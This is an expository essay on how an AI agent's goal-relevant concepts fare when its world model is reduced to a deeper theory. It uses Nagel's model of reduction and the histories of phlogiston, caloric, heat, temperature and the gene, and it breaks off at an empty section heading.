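# When an AI's world model is reduced to a deeper theory: which concepts to keep, revise or drop

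## What it means for a concept to survive a deeper theory

When scientists find a deeper theory of some part of the world, they keep some concepts of the older theory, revise others and drop the rest. Physicists kept temperature, revised some of the rules for mass and dropped phlogiston. What happens to a concept also matters to any agent, human or artificial, whose goal depends on it. Suppose someone tells an agent to keep a room warm. At first the agent thinks of the room as having a degree of warmth, which a heater raises and an open window lowers. Then it learns physics and thinks of the room as a very large number of moving particles, none of which is warm or cold. The agent now has to work out what, if anything, its instruction means.

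A *world model* is the representation an agent uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. Its *ontology* is the kinds of things, properties and states that exist according to the model. In the agent's first model these are rooms and temperatures, and in its second they are particles with positions and velocities. An *ontology shift* occurs when one ontology replaces another. A *utility function* gives each possible state or outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goal. A *goal-relevant concept* is one without which the goal is undefined. An agent that loses such a concept faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, named an "ontological crisis".

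Suppose an agent's first model describes a room only by its temperature T, and its utility function u(T) is 1 if T is at least 20 °C and 0 otherwise. The second model describes the room by a list s of the position and velocity of every particle. For N particles, s contains 6N numbers, none of which is a temperature, so u doesn't assign s a value. The agent may now predict the room's future better, but it can't tell which futures are good. With a function T(s) that computes temperature from the positions and velocities, it could score the new states by u(T(s)).

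### Nagel's model of reduction

Physics supplies a function of this kind for a gas through a *reduction*, the philosophical term for recovering a theory's laws, at least approximately, from another theory. Most later accounts of reduction start from the one the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other theory's assumptions. But the gas laws contain the term "temperature" and mechanics does not, and, apart from some trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that its premises lack. Nagel therefore set two conditions. *Connectability* requires extra assumptions, now called *bridge laws*, that link each missing term to terms of the reducing theory. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory and the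 bridge laws together.

Nagel's main example was the law of ideal gases, and a simplified derivation shows where the bridge law comes in. Take N atoms of a gas such as argon, whose atoms move singly, in a cubical box with sides of length L. An atom of mass m that meets a wall with speed v in the direction of that wall bounces back and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. Add up the forces from all the atoms, divide by the area of the wall, and assume that the atoms favour no direction. If E is the mean kinetic energy of one atom, p the pressure and V the volume, the result is

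pV = (2/3)NE.

Up to here there is only mechanics and a statistical assumption. The gas law that experimenters had established is

pV = NkT,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The gas law follows from the mechanical result if one adds the bridge law

E = (3/2)kT.

At 20 °C this is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per atom. (Nagel lets E and k stand for the gas as a whole, which removes the N.) Solving the bridge law for T gives the function the agent was missing, T(s) = 2E/3k, with E calculated from the velocities in the list.

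Only disordered motion counts toward temperature, so the agent must first subtract any motion that the atoms share. Otherwise it would mistake a wind of about 79 metres per second through a room full of argon for a temperature rise of ten degrees. Air needs a further adjustment because most of its molecules are pairs of atoms that also rotate.

Nagel considered whether a bridge law follows from the meanings of its words, is a convention, or is a factual hypothesis. He rejected the first option because most people who say that their milk is at 10 °C know nothing about molecules and are not talking about them. He thought the choice between the other two depends on how one sets out the theory. If the bridge law is the only link between molecular energy and anything a laboratory can measure, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. But if physicists first tie the theory to other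 measurements, such as viscosity or heat flow, the law is a factual hypothesis, because they can calculate the molecules' energy from those measurements and check whether it is proportional to temperature.

Nagel argued that redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy would not by itself recover the old gas law. The derived law would have the same wording but a different sense, and getting the old law back would still require the hypothesis that temperature in the old sense corresponds to temperature in the new. The same applies to instructions. An agent that rewrites "keep the room warm" as "keep the mean energy of the atoms above 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules" has kept its goal only if the two conditions occur together, which is a fact about the world that it has to find out.

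The algebra alone does not show which theory is deeper. Kuipers (1982) pointed out that one can reverse the standard argument and derive the kinetic hypothesis from the gas law and the bridge law. Nagel had already granted that deriving this one law would be worth little on its own. His case for the reduction rests on what else the kinetic theory yields. If one assumes that molecules have some size and attract each other, one can derive van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better than the ideal law does. Physicists also get values that agree when they calculate the number of molecules in a given volume of gas from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small grains in a liquid, and from the structure of crystals. One cannot derive these results from the ideal gas law by reversing the argument.

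A more serious difficulty for Nagel is that strict deduction fails even in textbook cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of Galileo's law of falling bodies, under which a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration increases as the body nears the centre of the earth. The increase is only about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres, but it makes the two theories inconsistent, so we cannot deduce Galileo's law from Newton's theory. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that we instead deduce a corrected version of the old theory, which need only closely resemble the original. Nagel later allowed approximations among the premises. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend the approach as the right analysis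 and hold that the remaining complaints are open philosophical questions, not refutations. That seems fair for physics, as long as the definition of reduction allows approximation. It is much less clear how close the resemblance must be for the old concepts to count as having survived.

### Better theories and finer ones

"Deeper" can mean two things. *Theoretical Relicts* (Robertson and Wilson 2023) distinguishes *horizontal reduction*, in which an older theory reduces to a better theory of the same phenomena, from *vertical reduction*, in which a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level theory that describes the same systems in finer detail.

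The reduction of Newtonian mechanics to special relativity is horizontal. Newton's formula for the momentum of a body with mass m and velocity v is mv. The relativistic formula is γmv, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + …

and c is the speed of light. For a rocket at 11 kilometres per second, γ differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion, which is why Newton's formula worked so well for so long. At half the speed of light it is wrong by about 15 per cent. The two theories answer the same questions about moving bodies, and where their answers differ, relativity has the better one. They are competitors.

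Statistical mechanics and the theory of molecular motion describe a gas at different levels of detail. The molecular theory follows the position and momentum of each molecule. Statistical mechanics discards most of that detail by *coarse-graining*, or grouping many fine states into one, but keeps information such as how quickly the gas will spread through its container. Physicists can construct the equations for the spreading from the equations for the molecules, but only if they assume a suitable starting state and the discarded details make no difference to how the coarse description develops. The equations for spreading eventually fail, because an isolated gas will return close to its starting state after an immense time. Within those limits, however, the coarse description is not a less accurate version of the fine one. Robertson and Wilson remark that it would be misguided to ask whether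 biology is less accurate than chemistry, since the two describe different aspects of things.

The warm room is a vertical case. The agent has learned what a temperature consists of without learning that its old model gave wrong temperatures, and it can go on using both descriptions.

The kind of reduction suggests what will happen to a theory's concepts, but each case still has to be judged separately. People commonly expect concepts to be dropped when a newer theory replaces their own, and kept when their theory is at a higher level than the one it is reduced to. UC San Diego's lecture slides *Reduction 1* report an argument of this sort by the philosopher Robert McCauley, who holds that elimination typically happens between theories at the same level, as when oxygen chemistry replaced phlogiston chemistry. But lens designers still use light rays, although a better theory of light has replaced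 the one that introduced them. And the philosopher Patricia Churchland has suggested that the study of the brain may break up psychological categories such as remembering, even though they belong to a higher-level theory.

### Retention, revision and elimination

*Retention* means keeping a concept as it is. The usual example is temperature. Engineers who accept that a gas consists of molecules still read the same thermometers and apply the same laws of thermodynamics. Mean kinetic energy is a *successor concept*, a concept in the new theory that takes over some or all of the old concept's role, but temperature remains in use alongside it. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar argues, however, that different kinds of system realise temperature in different physical ways. If so, E = (3/2)kT is the bridge law for one kind of system, not for temperature in general.

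*Revision* means keeping a concept but changing its content or boundaries. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (McQueen, 2015) explains that Newtonian mechanics lets one find the mass of a whole by adding up the masses of its smallest parts, while special relativity does not. In the warm room, fifty cubic metres of argon at ordinary pressure has a mass of about 80 kilograms. The disordered motion of its atoms has about 7.6 million joules of energy. Dividing by c² shows that the gas has about 85 billionths of a gram more mass than the sum of its atoms' masses at rest. No ordinary scale would register the difference, but it means that adding up the masses of the parts does not give the exact mass of the whole. Physicists kept the word "mass" and the quantity even though this principle, which had looked like part of what "mass" means, turned out to be false.

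*Elimination* means no longer using a concept. Chemists once thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. After accepting the oxygen theory of combustion, they dropped the concept rather than keeping "phlogiston" as a name for something the new theory describes better.

### Two questions about a concept

All three outcomes concern whether the old concept, perhaps after some repair, still describes anything. An agent with a goal must also decide whether it should still care about what the concept describes. People often confuse these two questions and argue that because something is only particles, it does not matter.

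Nagel wrote that if scientists one day find the full physical and chemical conditions under which headaches occur, they will have explained headaches, not shown them to be illusory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* likewise describes as normal the view that if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. These claims are descriptive and don't bear on how much headaches or thoughts matter.

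*Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses warmth to separate description from value judgment. Someone who learns about molecules may say that there is really no such thing as heat. This can mean that nothing is warm at the bottom level of physics, which is true. It can also mean that only heat of that bottom-level kind would have been worth wanting, which no measurement supports. The entry then compares two agents that are both consistent and accept the same physics. One has come to value the disordered motion of particles just as it used to value warmth, while the other has dropped every attitude it had to warmth. In the notation used earlier, the first scores states by u(T(s)) and the second gives every state zero. Both would predict the same thermometer readings, so an argument that one of them has gone wrong must draw on something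 besides physics.

An instruction can also keep its purpose when a concept in it turns out to describe nothing. An eighteenth-century householder might order a servant to keep the air of a sickroom from filling with phlogiston. According to the chemistry of the day, burning and breathing added phlogiston to the air until it could support neither. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so on a literal reading the servant obeys the order whatever he does. But the householder wanted the patient to be able to breathe, so a servant who has learned about oxygen and no longer believes in phlogiston still has good reason to open the window.

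## What happened to phlogiston, caloric, heat and the gene

### Phlogiston

The chemistry behind the householder's order came mainly from Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and the first to use "phlogiston" as a noun. Stahl held that metals, like anything that burns, contain phlogiston and lose it when strong heat turns them into a dull powder, then called a calx and now called an oxide. His idea dominated chemistry by the 1760s.

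The idea connected many facts. It made burning and the calcination of metals one process at two speeds. It also explained why metals are malleable and their calxes are not, since phlogiston was supposed to make a metal malleable. Chemists could also run the process backwards. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes how Stahl melted tin until an ash covered it, then stirred in a little oil or tallow, which turned the ash back into tin. He thought the fat had supplied the missing phlogiston. He also made sulphur, which burns, by combining charcoal with vitriolic acid, which doesn't. Something did pass between the substances in these experiments, but the experiments didn't show what it was or in which direction it went.

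From the start, the theory had trouble explaining why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. For example, 100 grams of tin gives about 127 grams of calx. Chemists had known of such gains for decades before Stahl, who offered several inconsistent explanations. In 1772 the French chemist Guyton de Morveau showed that the gain was general among metals. He suggested that phlogiston is lighter than air and so buoys up the metal that contains it. This effect is far too small to explain the gain, because buoyancy takes off only the weight of the air a body displaces, which for 100 grams of tin is less than 0.02 grams.

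Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in closed vessels and found in 1774 that they gained about as much weight as the air lost. His *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle Which Combines with Metals* (1775) describes heating an ounce of mercury calx without charcoal or fat. The calx needed more heat than it did with charcoal, but it still gave off air and turned back into mercury. On Stahl's theory, a calx needs phlogiston to become a metal again, and nothing in the retort contained any. One way to save the theory was to suppose that phlogiston could pass through glass.

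Lavoisier later ran the reaction in both directions. He kept mercury close to boiling for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Red calx formed, the air shrank to between 42 and 43 cubic inches, and the remaining air put out a candle. He collected 45 grains of the calx and heated it more strongly. It gave 41½ grains of mercury and 7 to 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned with a dazzling light. The calx had therefore released the volume of gas that the air had lost. The calx also weighed 3½ grains more than the mercury it gave, which is close to the 3.3 grains of oxygen in 45 grains of mercury oxide, calculated from modern atomic weights. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist who had also found this gas, named it "dephlogisticated air". He thought it fed flames so well because it had little phlogiston and room for more. Lavoisier called it oxygen.

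Meanwhile some chemists thought they had phlogiston in a bottle. In 1766 Henry Cavendish dissolved metals in dilute acid and collected an "inflammable air" that he put at 7 to 11 times lighter than common air. We call it hydrogen, and it is about 14 times lighter. Cavendish took it to come from the metal's phlogiston. If that was right, a calx ought to absorb the gas and turn into metal, and in 1783 Priestley made this happen. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, recounts how he used a burning lens to heat lead calx in inflammable air. The gas disappeared and lead appeared. In modern notation, for the simplest oxide of lead, the reaction is

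PbO + H₂ → Pb + H₂O.

Lavoisier replied that the calx must have lost weight, and that the lost oxygen must have joined the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had missed the water because he had collected his gases over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

This did not settle the matter, because Cavendish had a new version of the theory in which hydrogen was water plus phlogiston and oxygen was water minus phlogiston. When the two gases burn together, the phlogiston cancels and leaves water. When a metal calcines, it gives its phlogiston to the incoming oxygen, which becomes water and stays in the calx. For reactions among metals, calxes, water and these two gases, Cavendish's accounts balance as well as Lavoisier's, and Cavendish remarked that it would be very hard to decide between them by experiment. Chang finds this version free of contradictions, but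 Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018) object in a second paper, *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, that it clashed with Cavendish's own account of acids. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, who thought phlogiston was hydrogen in solid form, had a theory that was easier to test because it required many calxes to contain fixed air, now called carbon dioxide. Pure calxes turned out to contain none, and Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

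By then, according to Blumenthal and Ladyman, a detailed comparison overwhelmingly favored Lavoisier. Chang replies that the change was slower and less complete than people usually suppose, and he lists the new theory's failures. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid has none. He believed that burning needs oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without air and some substances burn in chlorine. These were real faults, but none concerned the composition of a calx, which Lavoisier had right and could demonstrate with a balance. Chang also argues that chemists should have kept phlogiston. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, adds that by the early nineteenth century the identification of phlogiston with hydrogen was well enough established that keeping the term would have been reasonable.

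Much of phlogiston theory survived after chemists dropped phlogiston itself. They still treat burning and calcination as one kind of reaction and still call the reverse process reduction. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, match the loss of phlogiston to the loss of electrons. When tin turns to calx, its atoms give up electrons to oxygen, so something leaves the metal even though the calx weighs more than the tin did. The modern concept of oxidation also covers reactions without oxygen, such as sodium burning in chlorine.

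Chemists also lost some explanations for a time when they dropped phlogiston. The Scottish geologist James Hutton praised the discovery of oxygen but kept phlogiston beside it, because weighing the products of a coal fire does not explain its light and heat. In *Phlogiston After Oxygen*, Allchin interprets such late defenders as asking about what we now call energy. Phlogiston had also explained why metals are alike. Lavoisier listed the metals as separate elements and had no other explanation for their similarity. Physicists found one only around 1900, in the electrons that move freely through a metal.

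### Caloric

Lavoisier's table of simple substances began with light and *caloric*, a weightless fluid that he thought caused heat. In his theory, caloric particles pushed each other apart, so a body that absorbed caloric expanded, and if it absorbed enough, it melted and then became a gas. Oxygen gas was oxygen combined with caloric, and a fire was hot because burning released the caloric. Morris argues in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory* that historians are wrong to treat the theory as an appendage to Lavoisier's chemistry.

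The useful part of the theory was that nothing creates or destroys caloric. When a hot body meets a cold one, the first must lose exactly what the second gains:

m₁c₁(T₁ − T) = m₂c₂(T − T₂),

where m is mass, c is specific heat (the heat that warms a unit of mass by one degree), T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures and T is the final one. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, an American-born soldier and physicist, used this method while arguing that caloric did not exist. In 1798 Rumford, in *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat*, described dropping 1,016½ grains of gun-metal at 210 °F into the equivalent of 4,590 grains of water at 59½ °F. The mixture settled at 63 °F. The water had warmed by 3½ degrees and the metal had cooled by 147, so the specific heat of the metal is about 0.11 times that of water. Students still do this experiment. It works whether heat is a fluid or a form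 of energy, as long as none escapes and no work is done.

The theory also helped to solve a puzzle about sound. Newton's formula for the speed of sound in a gas is

v = √(p/ρ),

where p is the pressure and ρ the density. For air at 20 °C it gives about 290 metres per second, but the true speed is about 343. According to Finn, in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, physicists had lived with a gap of almost 20 per cent for over a century. Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes. Pierre-Simon Laplace saw that it does not. The wave squeezes the air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape, so the air becomes warmer and pushes back harder.

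Laplace explained the warming by caloric. Air that expands as it is heated takes in extra caloric, which becomes latent, or hidden from the thermometer, and squeezing the air makes it show itself again. Air therefore needs more heat to warm by one degree when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed. If γ is the ratio of those two specific heats, the corrected formula is

v = √(γp/ρ).

Laplace's 1816 paper *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* estimated γ, the ratio of air's specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume, at 1.5 from recent measurements of the heat given off by air at two pressures. For air at six degrees, this raised Newton's predicted speed of sound from 282 to 345 metres per second. The measured speed was 337.

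The agreement was partly luck. The experimenters had found that air at 1.36 times ordinary pressure gave off 1.24 times as much heat, and Laplace got γ by dividing 0.36 by 0.24. Finn gives the modern figure for the heat as 1.36, which would have made γ equal to 1 under Laplace's rule, meaning no correction. But the formula was right. A better experiment in 1822 put γ at 1.3748, which gives a speed of 331 metres per second, and the modern value of 1.40 gives 334. Physicists still use the formula, and they derive it by assuming that no heat flows during the vibration, without saying what heat is.

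In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot based the first general theory of heat engines on caloric. He thought a steam engine does work because caloric passes from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, with none lost on the way, much as a waterwheel works because water falls. Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can get more work from the same caloric than a reversible one, which can also run backwards and use work to carry caloric from cold to hot. If a better engine existed, part of its work could drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler. The rest of the work would come from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible.

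Carnot's conclusion survived, although his premise about caloric was false. According to Young's *Heat, work and subtle fluids* (2015), the German physicist Rudolf Clausius needed to change the argument only slightly in 1850. Clausius let the engine turn some of the heat into work and pass on the rest. A better engine would then no longer create energy, but the pair of engines would move heat from cold to hot with no other effect. Clausius took that to be impossible. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_c and T_h are the absolute temperatures of the condenser and the boiler. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, that is 26 per cent. Of every 1,000 joules that leave the boiler, at least 740 reach the condenser and at most 260 become work. In Carnot's account, all 1,000 would reach the condenser. Carnot himself had doubts, and left notes proposing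 that heat is a motion of molecules.

### How heat outlived caloric

The evidence against caloric came from experiments on friction. While supervising the boring of cannon in Munich, Rumford noticed how hot the brass became. One explanation in the caloric theory was that metal holds less caloric when cut into chips, so boring releases the excess. Rumford tested this by comparing chips from the borer with thin slips cut by a saw. Both warmed cold water equally, so cutting up the metal had not changed its capacity for heat.

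He then had horses turn a brass cylinder weighing 113 pounds against a blunt steel borer, at 32 turns a minute. In half an hour the cylinder went from 60 °F to 130 °F, while the borer scraped off only 837 grains of dust, 1/948 of the cylinder's weight. To supply the heat, the dust would have had to give up 66,360 degrees. He repeated the boring with the cylinder in a box of nearly 19 pounds of cold water, which boiled after two and a half hours. Since the supply of heat showed no sign of running out, he concluded that heat could not be a material substance and was probably motion. A few hours of boring cannot prove that the supply was unlimited, but the experiment does show that any hidden store would have had to be very large and was not in the dust, the air or the water.

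James Joule found how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), he first worked out a rough figure from the cannon experiment. A horse does about 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute (a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot), or 4,950,000 in 150 minutes. The heat produced in that time would have warmed 26.58 pounds of water by 180 °F, which gives 1,034 foot-pounds for each pound of water and each degree. This figure is too high, as one would expect, because some heat escaped and some warmed the box.

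His own apparatus was a paddle-wheel in a closed vessel of water, driven by two falling lead weights of about 29 pounds each. He let them fall about 63 inches, twenty times in 35 minutes. This warmed the water by little more than half a degree Fahrenheit, so he had to correct carefully for heat passing to and from the room. Water gave a value of 772 foot-pounds, mercury gave averages of 773 and 775, and iron rubbed on iron gave 774 and 776. The modern value is 778. If friction merely squeezed out caloric already present, we would have no reason to expect water, mercury and iron to release it at the same rate per unit of work.

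Joule wanted to add that friction converts mechanical power into heat. Young explains that the Royal Society's referee, Michael Faraday, had him remove this claim because a fixed rate of exchange does not prove conversion. The paddle-wheel experiment alone did not prove it. But Joule had spent the 1840s finding similar rates with electric currents and compressed air, and it was hard to see what other than conversion could explain them all.

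Physicists dropped caloric but kept the word "heat", which now means energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one because of the difference in temperature. A body therefore doesn't contain any particular amount of heat. A litre of water at 20 °C rises to 21 °C if it receives about 4,200 joules from a flame, and also if a paddle does 4,200 joules of work on it. The water ends up in the same state either way, so we cannot say how much of its energy is heat. Physicists also kept the measured specific heats, the latent heats of melting and boiling, and Joseph Fourier's 1822 equation for how heat spreads through a solid, none of which depends on heat being a fluid.

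### Temperature beyond gases

Temperature measurements remained valid after the reduction, but Sklar argues that the bridge law for a gas, E = (3/2)kT, does not apply to every system. It is far off for the electrons that carry current in a copper wire. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so most of them must occupy fast-moving states even at absolute zero. Their mean kinetic energy is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, more than a hundred times that of an argon atom at room temperature. An agent that applied T(s) = 2E/3k to them would conclude that the wire was hotter than 30,000 degrees.

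A definition that covers both cases uses *entropy*. If W is the number of fine states a system could be in, given its energy, its entropy is S = k ln W. Its temperature is then given by

1/T = dS/dE,

where the volume and the number of particles stay fixed and E is now the total energy of the system, not the mean energy of one atom. The definition describes how much the number of available states grows when the system gains a little energy. Suppose a small amount of energy passes from body A to body B. The entropy of A falls and that of B rises, and the total increases if dS/dE is larger for B. Energy therefore tends to flow to the body with the larger dS/dE, which is the colder one if both temperatures are positive. The flow stops when the two values are equal, just as heat stops flowing when two thermometers agree.

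The old bridge law follows as a special case. For a gas of N single atoms, W is proportional to E^(3N/2), so S is (3/2)Nk ln E plus a constant. Differentiating gives 1/T = 3Nk/2E, so the mean energy per atom, E/N, is (3/2)kT.

The new definition also allows temperatures below absolute zero, which mean kinetic energy never could. The nuclei of some atoms behave like small magnets, or *spins*. In a magnetic field each spin of the simplest kind has a low-energy position and a high-energy one, and we can call the difference ε. With four spins there is one way for all of them to be low. There are four ways for one to be high, six ways for two, four ways for three and only one way for all four. Past the halfway point, adding energy reduces the number of available states, so dS/dE is negative and T is negative too. For a large number N of spins, of which n are high,

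T = ε / (k ln((N − n)/n)).

T is about 0.91ε/k if a quarter of the spins are high, and about −0.91ε/k if three quarters are. The system at negative temperature is hotter, because it gives up energy to any system at a positive temperature.

Purcell and Pound produced this negative-temperature state in a crystal of lithium fluoride (*A Nuclear Spin System at Negative Temperature*, 1951). They reversed the magnetic field faster than the spins could follow, which left most of the spins in the high-energy position. The state lasted for minutes because the spins exchange energy with each other much faster than with the rest of the crystal, which stayed at an ordinary temperature. *Consistent Thermostatistics Forbids Negative Absolute Temperatures* (Dunkel and Hilbert, 2014) proposed defining entropy by counting all states up to a given energy, which makes every temperature positive. But *Gibbs,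 Boltzmann, and Negative Temperatures* (Frenkel and Warren, 2015) showed that, under this definition, two bodies can be in equilibrium with each other and have different temperatures. That seems a serious drawback, since the oldest use of temperature is to predict which way heat will flow.

### From Mendel's factors to annotated genes

Biologists first inferred genes by counting offspring. In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported crossing round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones. All the offspring were round, but in the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained such ratios by supposing that each plant has two factors for a trait, passes on one at random, and shows the wrinkled form only if it has two wrinkled factors. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" for such factors in 1909 and deliberately left open what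 they were made of.

Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in New York located genes on chromosomes. Working with fruit flies, Morgan found that some traits tend to be inherited together, and reasoned that their genes lie on the same chromosome. Pairs of chromosomes sometimes swap segments, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes that are far apart. In 1913 his student Alfred Sturtevant used how often two genes separated to measure the distance between them. The genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in 29.7 per cent of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0 per cent. If the genes lie in a line, white and miniature should separate in about 32.7 per cent of cases, and they did so in 33.7 per cent. Biologists came to picture genes as beads on a string. They took each bead to be the unit that affects a trait, the unit that mutates and the unit that chromosomes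 swap whole.

Seymour Benzer, an American physicist who had turned to biology, showed in the 1950s that the gene, once pictured as a bead, has smaller parts. He collected thousands of mutants of a virus that infects bacteria. All had damage in one short region of their DNA, and none could grow in a certain strain of bacteria. If he crossed two mutants and even one descendant in many millions grew in that strain, the two must have swapped DNA between their damaged points. This let him map mutations far too close together to tell apart in flies. In another test he infected that strain with two mutants together. If the viruses grew, each had supplied a working function that the other lacked, so the damage lay in two different functional units.

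The bead's three roles turned out to belong to stretches of DNA of different sizes. Benzer used *cistron* for the unit of function, *muton* for the smallest unit that can mutate, and *recon* for the smallest unit that can be exchanged. A cistron is usually hundreds or thousands of DNA letters long, while mutation and exchange can involve a single letter. Molecular biologists used "gene" for something like the cistron, the stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and hardly anyone now speaks of mutons or recons.

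In 1977 the laboratories of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that the coding stretch of a gene need not be continuous. Cells copy a gene into RNA, cut out long pieces called *introns*, and splice together the remaining *exons*. The human gene for the muscle protein dystrophin covers about 2.2 million letters, but the finished RNA has about 14,000. Cells can also splice RNA from the same gene in different ways. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* has four groups of alternative exons, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and the finished RNA contains one from each. That allows 38,016 different products, which is more than the number of genes the fly has.

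The ENCODE project set out to find all the working parts of the human genome. In 2007 its pilot study of one per cent of the genome showed that cells copy much more of the DNA into RNA than biologists had expected, and that many of the copies overlap. In response, Gerstein and colleagues (2007), in *What Is a Gene, Post-ENCODE?*, defined a gene by its final functional products, which can be proteins or RNAs. Under their definition, products belong to the same gene if the DNA sequences that code for them overlap. If one protein comes from exons 1 and 2 and another from exons 2 and 3, they share a gene. A third protein made only from exon 4 has its own gene, even if the cell copies all four exons into a single RNA. The definition excludes introns and the regions that switch genes on and off.

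Genome annotation in 2025 and 2026 follows a more practical convention. In GENCODE, the main reference catalogue for human and mouse, a gene is a record with a stable identifier, a start and an end on one strand of a chromosome (introns included), a type such as "protein-coding", and a list of the RNA transcripts assigned to it. The human catalogue contains a little over 19,000 protein-coding genes and roughly 35,000 genes for long RNAs that do not code for proteins. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge et al., 2025) attributes the dramatic growth in long non-coding RNA genes to new machines that can read long RNA molecules whole. Annotators list these as genes even though most of the RNAs have no known function and the 2007 definition requires a functional product. The committee that names human genes uses an even looser definition. It requires a DNA segment that contributes to a trait or function, but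 accepts evidence from sequence or transcription where no one has shown a function.

### Did molecular biology reduce classical genetics?

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether this history is a reduction in Nagel's sense. Schaffner, who had proposed deducing a corrected version of the old theory, thought it was. Hull (1974), in *Philosophy of Biological Science*, objected that no manageable bridge laws connect the two sets of terms. For example, a gene variant is called "dominant" if it shows its effect in a single copy. This may happen because one working copy makes enough of an enzyme, or because a faulty protein spoils the good ones it joins. One molecular change can also fit different classical terms. The single-letter change behind sickle-cell disease is recessive with respect to the disease, since a person needs two copies to have it, but not with respect to the haemoglobin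 in the blood, since one copy is enough to produce the altered form.

In *1953 and All That*, Kitcher (1984) argued that classical genetics has few general laws to derive from molecular biology, and that molecular detail can make an explanation worse. For example, genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because chromosomes line up in pairs and the members of each pair go to different cells. Anything that paired and separated in this way would give the same ratios, whatever it was made of. Kitcher accepted that molecular biology extends classical genetics by explaining things that classical genetics took for granted, such as how genes replicate.

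Waters (1990), in *Why the Antireductionist Consensus Won't Survive*, answered that classical geneticists claimed that a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait when the surroundings and the other genes are the same, not that a gene produces a trait by itself. Molecular biologists can identify these differences. For example, in 1990 Bhattacharyya and colleagues traced the wrinkled shape of Mendel's peas to about 800 extra letters of DNA in a gene for an enzyme that branches starch. Without the working enzyme, the seeds build up sugar, take in more water, and shrivel when they dry. Kitcher's point about chromosomes stands, but it covers how genes are passed on and not what they do.

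Griffiths and Stotz (2013), in *Genetics and Philosophy*, hold that biologists now work with more than one concept of the gene. They use the classical concept to trace inherited differences and the molecular one to identify sequences by their products. The two often pick out the same stretch of DNA, but not always. Many adults of European descent can digest milk because of a single-letter change that keeps the lactase gene active after childhood. The change is inherited as a dominant Mendelian factor, but it lies about 14,000 letters from the start of the lactase gene, inside an intron of *MCM6*, a neighbouring gene unrelated to milk digestion. The site therefore counts as a gene for digesting milk under the classical concept but not under the molecular one.

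The parties agree on nearly all the biology. Hull and Kitcher are right that nobody has derived classical genetics from molecular biology term by term, but molecular biologists can often explain a particular classical gene completely, as Waters says. The lactase case counts against simply equating the classical gene with the molecular gene, but the inherited difference can still be explained in molecular terms, by a single letter of DNA.

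The table compares the four concepts, with temperature included under heat.

| Concept | Kept | Changed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | The observed reactions; the grouping of burning with calcination; the use of charcoal to turn calxes back into metals | The transfer of phlogiston out of a metal became a transfer of electrons | The substance itself, and the explanation it gave of why metals are alike |
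| Caloric | Mixing calculations; specific and latent heats; Fourier's equation; Laplace's formula for sound; Carnot's limit on engines | In Carnot's theory, part of the heat now becomes work | The fluid, and the rule that nothing creates or destroys heat |
| Heat and temperature | Thermometer readings; the direction in which heat flows | Heat became energy in transfer; temperature became 1/T = dS/dE, which allows negative values | The idea that a body contains a definite amount of heat |
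| Gene | Mendel's ratios; chromosome maps; the tracing of inherited traits | One unit became several; annotators now draw a gene's boundaries from its transcripts | The indivisible bead, and the rule that each gene makes one protein |

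## The view that the fit between old and new theory decides

Temperature survived its reduction almost intact, the gene split into several concepts, and phlogiston disappeared. One group of philosophers explains these outcomes by how closely the old theory matches what can be derived from the new one. They hold that we should keep the old theory's ontology if the match is close and replace it if the match is poor. Most cases lie in between, so survival is a matter of degree. The view began with Schaffner's corrected version of Nagel's model, and Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and John Bickle developed it.

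### Building an image of the old theory

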